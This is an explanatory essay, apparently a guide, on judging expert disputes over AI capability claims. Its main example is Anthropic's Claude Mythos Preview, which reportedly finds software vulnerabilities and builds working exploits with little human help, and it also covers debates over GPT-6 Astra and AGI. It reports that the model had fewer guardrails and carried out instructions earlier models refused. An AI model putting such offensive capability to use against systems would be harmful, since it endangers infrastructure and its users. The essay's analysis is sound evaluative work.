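# How to weigh expert disagreement over AI capability announcements when little evidence is public

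## The Mythos announcement and the reactions to it

A capability announcement is a company's public statement that an AI model can do something new, or do it much better, whether or not the company releases the model. When the capability sounds dangerous, risk officials, whose job is to prevent large harms (financial regulators, central bankers, heads of security agencies), often take the statement as a warning. Practitioners, who do the work the claim is about, often call the alarm overblown. Everyone else has to interpret the disagreement, usually before much evidence is public.

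One such disagreement followed the AI company Anthropic's announcement of a model named Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic said it would not offer the model to the public, so people could not try it for themselves at the time. Stronger models have followed, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the company's later Claude Fable models as a way to release Mythos-level capabilities more broadly.

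### What Anthropic announced

The claim was about security flaws in software. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone make the program do something its owner would forbid, such as crash, leak data or hand over control of the machine. An exploit is a working method, usually a piece of code, for taking advantage of that mistake. Many vulnerabilities never get an exploit, so a count of vulnerabilities is not a count of possible attacks. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about, and a patch is the fix they issue once they do.

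Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave three examples, all of which had since been patched. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. FFmpeg, a video library used by many services, had a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model had combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control. Anthropic said the model found nearly all of the vulnerabilities without human steering.

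Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the technical detail in a companion post the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, and put most weight on exploits. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Engineers at the company with no formal security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a complete one the next morning. The team wrote that it had not trained the model for any of this, and that the skill came with general improvement in coding and reasoning. It also wrote that some finds were less alarming, and thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit.

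Outsiders could check very little of this. Over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, and Carlini and colleagues argued that describing them would be irresponsible. They conceded that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes of some of the undisclosed findings. When the company later releases a document, anyone can check it against its hash to confirm that it already existed in April. Contractors paid by Anthropic had reviewed 198 of the vulnerability reports by hand. The model itself had rated the severity of the rest.

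Alongside the two posts, Anthropic published a system card, a document in which a developer reports the tests it ran on a model and their results. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview is well over two hundred pages long and covers many topics besides security, including biological weapons and the model's tendency to take reckless actions. It was Anthropic's first system card for a model that it was not putting on general sale.

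Part of the evidence in the card comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let people compare models. In each of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, the model gets a rough description of a known flaw in real open-source software and has to reproduce the flaw. Mythos Preview scored 83%, against 67% for Opus 4.6. On Cybench, a set of puzzles from security competitions, it solved all 35 that Anthropic ran, on every attempt. As Anthropic acknowledged, a perfect score means the benchmark is no longer informative. Both results are vendor-reported, meaning that the company that built the model produced and published them itself.

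Scores like these depend on both the model and its harness (also called a scaffold), the software around the model that supplies tools and instructions and lets it try repeatedly. A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs a harness to hunt for flaws. Anthropic used a simple harness that gave the model a sealed-off copy of a program with its source code and a short instruction to find a vulnerability. Many copies of the model worked in parallel, each on a different file, and a last copy reviewed the reports to discard the trivial ones.

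Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, through the harness, the wording of the instructions, or a larger budget. Poor elicitation makes a strong model look weak. In outside tests reported in the system card, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the testers' cap on how much text it could process, so their results were a lower bound on what it could do.

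The last part of the announcement was Project Glasswing, a restricted release that gave only selected users access to the model. Anthropic brought in eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and extended access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. The aim was to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before other developers' models caught up. Anthropic said in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for dangerous capabilities, had not required it to hold the model back. Restricting a release also limits who can check the developer's claims about the model.

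### Reactions from April to the end of May

Officials were the first to react. On the day of the announcement, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, gathered the heads of the largest American banks at the Treasury to make sure they knew of the risk and were taking precautions. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), those summoned included the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. People familiar with the meeting took Powell's presence as a sign of concern about the financial system as a whole. The meeting was arguably less dramatic than "urgently" suggests, since many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry gathering. On 10 April Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, said that Anthropic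 had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". The Bank of Canada met Canadian lenders the same day.

Within the week, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, wrote two short pieces doubting the announcement. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he admitted that he had not used the model and bet that it was "probably not as bad as they say", but he still wanted government oversight of what companies may release. He was firmer in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, where he wrote, "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played." He argued that Anthropic had made the test easier than real life by switching off sandboxing, the barrier that confines a program if something goes wrong. He also argued that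 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified setting, and that Mythos Preview was only incrementally better than other recent models.

The security company Aisle reported that small, cheap models could reproduce much of Anthropic's analysis. According to NewsX (Ziyauddin, 2026), Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, replied on X, "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion".

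Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, was only partly sceptical, though he is usually counted among the sceptics. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, published on 13 April, he called the announcement "very much a PR play" and complained that reporters were repeating the company's talking points. In the same post he wrote that the new models were more sophisticated at attack and that everyone panicking was "correct about the problem", even if nobody could say whether the change had come six months earlier or would come six months later. He objected to the idea that one company's model was the turning point.

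Others also mixed the two attitudes. The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells*, an AFP report from 12 April, quotes David Sacks, who heads President Trump's council of technology advisers, as saying that the world had "no choice" but to take the threat seriously, but also that Anthropic had "a history of scare tactics". Alex Stamos, of the security startup Corridor, mocked Anthropic's marketing but predicted that AI agents would fight each other across computer networks. Wendy Whitmore of Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, expected some kind of catastrophic AI-related attack by the end of the year.

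The Bank of England put Mythos on the agenda of its Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, where bank chiefs meet the Treasury, the financial regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre. Before the group met, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, told an audience at Columbia University on 14 April that Anthropic might have found "a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). The group's statement after its meeting on 22 April was much calmer and found the industry "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). A day later, Davidson's *BoE Pushes Banks To Combat Anthropic Mythos-Type AI Risk* (2026) reported that the Bank and the trade body UK Finance were warning banks and insurers to strengthen their defences.

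British authorities had hardened their tone by mid-May. On 15 May the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA (the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct) said jointly that current frontier models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and were faster and cheaper. The statement was about frontier models in general and set no new rules for firms. It also came before British banks could try Mythos Preview. In an interview later that month, Bailey attributed the delay to the process with the US administration, according to teiss' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*. Wall Street banks had begun testing the model in April, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic's Mythos With Banks* (2026).

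In Washington, the debate turned to rules for releasing models. The Trump administration had started by repealing its predecessor's requirements for AI safety testing. In late April the White House's cyber office met technology and security companies, and on 4 May the press reported two ideas under discussion: Pentagon-led safety tests for models that government bodies use, and an executive order setting up a group to examine how officials might review new models before release. AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026), summarising the New York Times, names Mythos as the immediate catalyst. One source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said the testing framework was in the works before Mythos appeared, so the announcement may have sped up a policy change more than it caused one.

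Hassett described the strictest policy, under which developers would release models only after proof of safety, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 6 May 2026). The order prepared for Trump's signature two weeks later was much weaker, a voluntary framework for showing models to the government early. Trump called off the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Binkley, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, 2026). On 2 June he signed a voluntary version that gives the government access to certain models up to 30 days before wider release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026).

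The day before Trump called off the signing, Reuters published a survey of opinion in the security industry, which Insurance Journal ran as *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Isaac Evans, who founded the software security firm Semgrep, said, "I think there's a really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers." He called the model "a real technical advance", but he thought the official response went beyond anything known about how the capability would carry over into real attacks. A vulnerability researcher with early access to Mythos Preview said that AI had been finding more bugs than anyone could handle "for months if not years", and that the hard part was checking and fixing them without breaking systems. The researcher acknowledged that the new model found more with less instruction, which lowers the skill a user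 needs.

### What an outsider had to go on

After six weeks of public argument, the experts still disagreed, and most of them had never used the model. The New York Times' *Is Anthropic's new AI really that scary?* (2026) found that only a handful of the organisations with access would discuss it, while people without access were happy to comment. Pavel Gurvich, who runs the security company Tenzai, complained of "very bold claims that we can't assess". Anthony Grieco, the security chief at Cisco, had used the model and thought it significantly more powerful than existing systems in certain areas, but Cisco was a Glasswing partner. Grieco also told Reuters that users needed a rigorous harness and enough computing power to get the most from the model, so users with different setups could honestly have formed different impressions of it.

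Even the published numbers did not settle much. Anthropic described the model's benchmark results as a "striking leap", while the computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, saw "solid incremental progress" in the same CyberGym scores. Both had the arithmetic right, but the bank regulators needed to know how many more break-ins to expect, and they could not work that out from a gain of sixteen percentage points.

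In the spring of 2026, an outsider had a company's account of its own product and the opinions of experts who had seen different things and were often answering different questions. An outsider can do better than pick a favourite expert by working through the dispute in steps. The first is to split the announcement into claims that someone could check, then ask what each expert has seen, what each would lose by being wrong, and how much the company showed and withheld. Past announcements provide a starting probability, since some proved to be overclaims (stronger than the truth) and others underclaims (weaker than it). The next step is to correct the company's numbers and check whether the sceptics' counter-evidence tests the same claim. The outsider can then identify the independent tests that would settle the dispute, including those of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and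 compare the predicted harm with records of real attacks. The last step is to combine all of this and decide what to do while the dispute is still open.

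## Separate the announcement into claims that can be checked

Anthropic's launch post for Mythos Preview made three claims in consecutive sentences: the model had found thousands of serious flaws, such capabilities would soon "proliferate, potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely", and the fallout "could be severe". A reader can accept the first claim, about what the model had done, and still reject the last, which is a prediction, even though the three read as one argument. Stanislav Fort, chief scientist of the security company Aisle, complained that the announcement presented AI security work as "a single, integrated capability", according to Aisle's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity*. The complaint is reasonable, although Aisle sells a rival product.

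Splitting an announcement into claims starts with the company's own wording, because summaries can change the meaning. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by Schneier and David Lie (2026), described "thousands of vulnerabilities uncovered across every major operating system and browser". A reader of Schneier's blog objected that Anthropic had claimed thousands of flaws in total, "including some in" each of those systems, which is a much smaller claim. Anthropic had used both wordings, the careful one near the top of its post and the looser one further down. It is fairest to test the careful wording and treat the looser one as an extra claim that needs its own evidence.

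The next step is to split the announcement wherever one part could be true and another false, and to specify what the company left vague, such as which models the new one is better than and what date "soon" means. Each claim then needs an observation that would show it to be false. If nobody can name one, the claim is still too vague to argue about.

The Mythos announcement contains six separate claims. The main counter-evidence in the table comes from Aisle's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Anthropic had showcased a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Aisle gave the relevant code to eight small, cheap models, and all eight detected the flaw.

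| Claim | Evidence offered in April 2026 | Experts who addressed it | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model finds unknown flaws | Three patched examples; thousands more reported, nearly all undisclosed | Schneier accepted it; Newport did too, but said older models also did this | Most of the undisclosed reports turn out to be duplicates, harmless or mistaken |
| 2. It turns flaws into working exploits | 181 exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine; full control of ten fully patched open-source targets | Schneier accepted it; Marcus objected that the sandbox was off | Independent testers try the exploits on ordinary, fully defended systems, and they fail |
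| 3. It does so with little human help | A one-paragraph instruction; overnight results for engineers with no formal security training | Schneier accepted it; in Insurance Journal, an early user said weaker prompts now sufficed, while Grieco stressed the harness | Novices with the same model and a simple harness succeed only when an expert steps in |
| 4. It does so much better than other available models | 181 exploits against 2 for Opus 4.6; 83% against 67% on CyberGym | Newport, Marcus and Aisle disputed it; Schneier found the size of the advance unclear | Another model available in April 2026 does about as well with the same tasks, hints, tools and budget |
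| 5. Attackers with such a model would cause much more harm | An argument from the model's skills; an estimate that cybercrime already costs about $500 billion a year | In Insurance Journal, Evans and the former FBI official Cynthia Kaiser played it down; Schneier shared the worry but not the timetable | Criminals get such models, and successful attacks and losses stay on their earlier trend |
| 6. Others will soon have equal models | The pace of recent progress; skills that came without special training | Schneier expected it; in Insurance Journal, Nick Adam of the financial company State Street expected the remaining barriers to fall quickly | No other developer matches the April results by April 2027 |

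The one-year deadline for claim 6 is a judgment call, because Anthropic wrote only that it would "not be long". The claim came true in less than a year. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had placed a model at its "critical" level for cybersecurity for the first time. A model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI was classifying its own product, but it had accepted a slower release to add safety tests.

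### Where the experts agreed and where they parted

Few of the prominent sceptics denied claim 1. Newport objected that it was old news, since Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 exploitable zero-days. Aisle had its own evidence that AI finds flaws. It had been using its own AI system to look for them since mid-2025, and the results included 15 publicly catalogued flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

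The experts disagreed about claim 4, which needs to be split further into finding flaws and exploiting them. The two sides were closer on finding flaws than their headlines suggested. Carlini and colleagues themselves called existing models "extremely competent at finding vulnerabilities" and advised defenders to start using them at once. The large gap they reported was in exploiting flaws. Besides reporting the Firefox result, they ran their models from roughly 7,000 starting points in about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, full control of the program, ten times. Newport cited the CyberGym scores in his rebuttal and mentioned neither comparison. But Carlini and colleagues compared Mythos Preview only with Anthropic's earlier models, which is too narrow a test of a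 claim about every available model.

The number of sceptics on claim 4 was also a poor guide to the amount of evidence against it, because several of them relied on the same test. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, names Schneier, Marcus and Newport among those who cited Aisle's test, in which the models received detailed hints. Newport listed four findings by outsiders. One of his readers pointed out that two of them, from Fort and the chief executive of the AI company Hugging Face, were the same experiment. A third was Schneier's opinion, which also relied on Aisle.

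Claim 5 divided people who agreed about the model's skills. Evans accepted the technical advance but doubted that it would carry over into real attacks. Kaiser, who now works at the security company Halcyon, told Insurance Journal that "our adversaries have gotten really good without AI" and that ransomware attacks already took under an hour. If attackers succeed with the methods they have, they may not be limited by a shortage of new flaws. Schneier and Lie gave a reason to worry anyway. The model was probably weakest on unusual software, such as the code in medical devices and industrial controls, but an attacker who knew such a field well could supply the missing expertise and let the model do the rest.

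Claims 4 and 5 are easy to confuse, and doubting one can strengthen the other. If cheap public models could already do everything Mythos Preview did, Anthropic's announcement was exaggerated, but the danger was also already public and a restricted release would contain very little of it. This explains how Schneier could seem to contradict himself. In the interview *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"*, he doubted that the model was a "step change", which is claim 4. When he wrote that the people panicking were right about the problem, he was talking about where all such models were heading.

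### Disputes over facts, words and actions

People can disagree in different ways about even a clearly separated claim. In a dispute over facts, the two sides expect to observe different things, so a test can change at least one side's mind. The dispute over claim 4 is factual, because Aisle and Anthropic should have predicted different results from giving several models a whole codebase and no hints.

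In a dispute over the meaning of a word, the two sides expect the same observations but describe them differently. Anthropic took the CyberGym scores as support for a "substantial difference" between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, while Newport called the same scores incremental progress. You can check whether a dispute is of this kind by asking both sides to say, without using the word, what they expect the model to do. If their answers match, further testing will not settle the dispute, and they may as well agree on a definition or drop the word.

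People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about what to do, because they weigh the drawbacks differently or disagree about who should decide. The software developer Simon Willison supported the restricted release on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Schneier and Lie thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but they objected to a private company choosing which infrastructure got defended first and wanted independent audits and funded access for academic researchers. Marcus thought the announcement was overblown but still wanted regulation.

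The word "overblown" covers all three kinds of dispute. It can mean that the model does less than the company reported, that the company described it too grandly, or that officials reacted too strongly. Evans meant the third, so a better benchmark score for Mythos Preview would not have answered his objection.

### GPT-6 Astra and "the AGI era"

The dispute over OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 was mostly about the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI system as intelligent as a human. Greg Brockman, the company's president, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." He told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT 6 Astra* noted that he did not declare it on the company's behalf. Several headlines left out that distinction.

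The company had substantial grounds. Astra could operate browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs without a custom connection to each. Fried reported that it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game in a demonstration, and that it helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* listed record results in computer use, software engineering and advanced mathematics. Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and goals without instructions.

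The critics mostly had a different idea of what AGI requires. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, applied a stricter standard. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he said he would be amazed if Astra had matched "all human cognitive capabilities". The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzle benchmark, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it called the result a major milestone but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, rejected the attempt to test for AGI because no definition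 was stable enough. Another OpenAI definition is "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans it meant, and smarter at what.

All these people could agree on every task Astra could and could not do and still disagree about AGI. OpenAI's leaders did not treat the term as precise. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took these remarks as a sign that AGI had become a marketing term. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term".

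Some factual questions remained. One was whether Astra fails at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Walsh was confident that people would find examples, and anyone with access could look for them. Another was what the 99.9% measured. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported warnings from outside researchers that Astra's scores depended on heavy prompt optimisation. ARC Prize's own tests show that the setup mattered a great deal. Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness, which let it carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% in one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps. That improvement came more from memory than from clever prompts. But the foundation thinks a future AGI should succeed in the standard harness, and Astra fell short by that criterion.

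To make Brockman's claim testable, a reader can take the charter's definition and replace each vague term with something countable:

> GPT-6 Astra does better than experienced professionals on more than half of a random sample of paid tasks, drawn from all occupations in proportion to each occupation's total wages. Nobody corrects it during the tasks. The graders do not know whose work they are judging, and OpenAI does not run the test.

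"Most" now means more than half by wages, "highly autonomous" means without corrections, and "humans" means people who do the job for a living. The phrase "all occupations" matters most, because Astra works through a computer and cannot fit a pipe or lift a patient. Including physical work could therefore decide the result before the test begins. Restricting the sample to computer work gives a different and more plausible claim. OpenAI's launch materials established neither version. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) reported that the materials left out GDPval, the company's own benchmark of economically valuable work.

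### Two common errors

Marcus and Newport both began their rebuttals of Anthropic by disputing something Anthropic had not written. Marcus first objected to the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman, who had worried about children accidentally blowing up the power grid. Newport quoted Friedman's warning that the power to hack any major infrastructure would reach "every criminal actor, terrorist organization and country, no matter how small". The column had many readers and deserved an answer, but refuting it does not refute any of Anthropic's six claims. Newport also argued at length that using AI to find flaws was not new, which Anthropic had never denied. Readers can usually catch this kind of mistake by comparing the rebuttal with the company's own words.

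Refuting one detail also does not refute the whole announcement. Marcus was right that the Firefox exploits ran with the browser's sandbox off, as Carlini and colleagues had disclosed in a footnote. The 181 exploits were therefore not ways to take over an ordinary user's computer, so claim 2 is weaker than it would seem from the number alone. But Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in the same experiment, so the comparison between the two models still supports claim 4 almost as well. The same post reported a separate browser exploit that did escape the sandboxes. Readers can judge such an objection by crossing out the faulty detail and checking which of the six claims lose support.

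People who were alarmed could make the same mistake in reverse, by treating one confirmed detail as proof of everything else. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was real, and OpenBSD's developers fixed it, which is good evidence for claim 1 but almost none for claim 5.

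## Ask what each expert has seen and what a mistake would cost them

Two experts can agree on how likely a claim is and still respond in opposite ways, because one would lose far more than the other by ignoring a true warning. They may also have seen different evidence, or stand to gain from a particular answer. An outsider who looks for these differences will often find that neither side of a stubborn dispute has been careless.

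### The cost of each mistake

Philosophers of science use the term inductive risk for the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough, and that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should want more certainty that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, since they can report a probability and let others decide. That approach would have suited the Mythos dispute, but the experts quoted in the press almost never gave a probability.

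Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), argued that the costs of error already matter when researchers classify their evidence. In one of her cases, a study of dioxin, pathologists had to decide whether borderline changes in rats' livers counted as tumours, and they reported different numbers from the same slides. Someone who fears missing a cancer risk has more reason to count the doubtful cases than someone who fears needless regulation.

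The security tests contained similar borderline cases. Aisle gave more than 25 models a short program that appears to have a common flaw but discards the dangerous input. Under Aisle's marking scheme, the right answer was that the program is safe for now but one careless edit could make it exploitable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the code correctly but still opened with a warning of a critical flaw, and Aisle gave it a borderline pass. A bank that fears missing a flaw might welcome that warning, while a volunteer maintainer overwhelmed by false reports would probably mark it as a failure.

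The effect on decisions is easy to calculate. Suppose someone gives a claim probability p and has to choose between acting and waiting. Let C be the cost of acting needlessly, when the claim is false, and L the loss from failing to act when the claim is true. Acting then wastes (1 − p) × C on average, and waiting loses p × L. Acting is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

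> p > C / (C + L)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability above which a person should act. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs.

An official and a security manager both give the Mythos claims a probability of 0.3. The official is deciding whether to make every large bank check its defences. The checks would cost far less than several banks failing at once, so L = 19C. That puts the threshold at 1/20, or 0.05, which is below 0.3, so the official should act. The manager is deciding whether to pull staff off their current work to prepare for a wave of AI-discovered flaws. If the wave never comes, known holes will have stayed open with no benefit, and the manager judges that C = 1.5L. That puts the threshold at 1.5/2.5, or 0.6, which is above 0.3, so the manager should carry on as before.

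The average losses confirm that the official is right to act and the manager is right to wait. If a needless check is a loss of 1 unit for the official, the average loss is 0.7 units from acting and 5.7 from waiting. If a missed warning is a loss of 1 unit for the manager, the average loss is 1.05 units from acting and 0.3 from waiting.

An observer therefore cannot infer people's beliefs from their behaviour. The official's alarm and the manager's calm show only that the official puts p above 0.05 and the manager puts it below 0.6. If new evidence moved both of them from 0.3 to 0.5, neither would act differently.

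The threshold also depends on the action. Bessent and Powell's meeting with the bank chiefs took little effort, since many of the executives were already in Washington. Hassett's idea of requiring developers to prove a model is safe before release could delay useful products for months, so it needs a much higher probability. An official could consistently support the meeting and oppose the rule.

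Newport advises people to "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone independent has verified them. That is defensible as a rule about what to believe, but it would not settle what the official should do. Even if the official cut the probability from 0.3 to 0.1, it would still be twice the official's threshold.

The formula can also justify almost any action if L is large enough. An official who imagines a loss 999 times the cost of acting will act on a probability of one in a thousand. Others can reasonably ask that official what the loss consists of and how much of it the action would prevent. C should also include the effect of false alarms, which make people less likely to heed the next warning.

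Officials may also be considering the consequences for themselves. An official who ignored a true warning could face a public inquiry, but calling a needless meeting would bring only some complaints. That gives officials a reason to act even when a warning is less likely to be true than the public interest would require.

### What practitioners and officials can see

Many practitioners were unimpressed by the alarm because they knew how break-ins usually happen. In *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* (2026), Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec called Mythos Preview "legitimately impressive", but wrote that most organisations are still breached through phishing, stolen passwords, exposed equipment and old, unpatched flaws. A new flaw matters only if attackers can reach it without spending more than they are willing to, and many flaws sit behind several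 other defences. Elze pointed out that the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used contains only a small fraction of all known flaws.

Elze had also seen earlier panics pass. Criminals once stole card data from one large retailer after another by the same method, until chip cards and better encryption made it much less profitable. He expected software to adapt to AI in a similar way. But he did not think defenders could relax, because the time between a flaw's disclosure and its use in attacks had been shrinking for years, and Mythos "pours gasoline" on that trend.

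Practitioners also knew that finding flaws was no longer the slowest part of the job. The early user in Insurance Journal had said this, and Elze worried that AI could find flaws in open-source projects faster than maintainers could fix them. In June, Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the project was finding many flaws but developers had patched almost none of them.

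The practitioners' observation is good evidence about defenders. If repairs are the bottleneck, it is a reason for more concern, although several of them offered it as a reason for less. Defenders have to check, rank and repair a long list of flaws without breaking anything, while an attacker needs only one that works, so a model that finds flaws faster could leave more of them open for attackers to use.

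Practitioners had not all seen the same things either. Cisco's Grieco told Insurance Journal that Mythos Preview scanned large amounts of code much faster and helped experienced staff reduce false alarms. It also had fewer guardrails than earlier models, so it would carry out instructions that they refused. Someone who tried the same work with an ordinary public model may have been testing its guardrails as much as its skill.

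Financial regulators worry about many institutions failing together. Suppose 100 banks each have a 1% chance of going offline on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more banks go offline together is less than one in ten million. If all the banks depend on one piece of software and fail only when it does, the chance that all 100 go offline together is 1%. In both cases, the average number of failures is one, and the security manager of a single bank faces a 1% risk. The difference matters mainly to someone responsible for the whole system, such as Powell or Bailey.

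Officials may also know things that the public does not. In late November 2026, there were rumours that an AI model had made a breakthrough in code-breaking. Schneier admitted in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (2026), published on 30 November, that he had "no inside knowledge—annoyingly!" Within days, the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised moving national security systems immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It cited recent discoveries that leading AI companies had disclosed to the government.

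Outsiders had to guess what the discoveries were. In *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), Schneier studied the NSA's list of algorithms for agencies to look out for and inferred that someone had broken elliptic-curve systems, which are commonly used to set up secure connections. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, tried to calm people by saying it saw no "immediate and widespread threat", though it still wanted faster upgrades. Schneier thought the most panicked statements were unwarranted but that the news seemed "real and important".

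The NSA's behaviour was more informative than the tone of its warning. According to a commentary that Schneier quoted, the agency was in such a hurry that it accepted a widely available hybrid of old and new encryption, against all its previous recommendations. It had probably learned something that made it reverse its advice. Bailey's dramatic remark at Columbia in April was weaker evidence of a private briefing, since anyone who had read Anthropic's announcement could have made it.

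Outsiders can also sound surer than their evidence allows. In his June post, Schneier called the idea that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws "just not true", but he also complained that Anthropic would not release details. One of his readers replied that nobody could be so definite without those details, and missing evidence does weaken a confident denial as well as a confident claim.

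### What each side had to gain

Schneier questioned Anthropic's motives in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, an essay for the Guardian in May. He thought the company was presenting a restriction it had to make as a virtue, because Mythos Preview was very expensive to run and Anthropic did not seem to have the resources for a general release. He also thought that hinting at the model's abilities without proving them was a good way to "juice the company's valuation".

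Anthropic did have this motive, but it would have wanted to publicise a true breakthrough at least as much as a false one, so the motive alone does not show which it was. The motive is a reason to distrust the company's choice of examples and adjectives. It is a weaker reason to distrust statements that Glasswing partners could check, because a false one might embarrass the company in front of its largest customers. Marcus credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint" for not releasing the model, but if Schneier was right about the shortage of resources, the company gave up less by holding it back than it appeared to.

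Aisle had an interest on the other side. When it launched, Aisle (2025) described its product as an AI system that finds, sorts and fixes software flaws by itself. In April it concluded that "the moat is the system, not the model", meaning that the lasting advantage lies in the software and expertise around a model. Aisle gains if AI can find flaws and nobody needs Mythos to do it, and it argued for both. According to The Next Web, it later pitched a product called Snapshot to organisations that could not get access to Mythos, particularly in Europe. Its argument may still be correct. Aisle published the full transcripts of its tests, so readers can check them without trusting the company.

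Other security companies also had reasons to favour one account. Kaiser, who played down the role of AI, works for a company that sells ransomware protection, and Whitmore, who predicted a catastrophe, works for one that sells defences. Commentators have audiences to keep, and many regular readers of Marcus and Newport expect them to be sceptical about AI.

Government agencies can use a threat to argue for more money or powers, but they do not all want the same thing. Insurance Journal reported that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk while other parts of the government were pushing for access to its model.

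Readers should check a claim about someone's interests as carefully as any other. People online, citing LinkedIn, have said that Schneier advises Aisle, which would matter because he relied on the company's test. Harvard's profile, *Mr. Bruce Schneier*, lists several positions, including his job at the software company Inrupt, but none at Aisle. Such profiles are often incomplete or out of date, so this does not rule the claim out. Schneier mentioned no tie when he praised the company's work in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) or when he cited it in April. The claim is unconfirmed, and it would be unfair to discount his opinion because of it.

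It would also change less than it might seem to, because Schneier was only citing Aisle's test and had already praised the company's results in February, before the Mythos dispute.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

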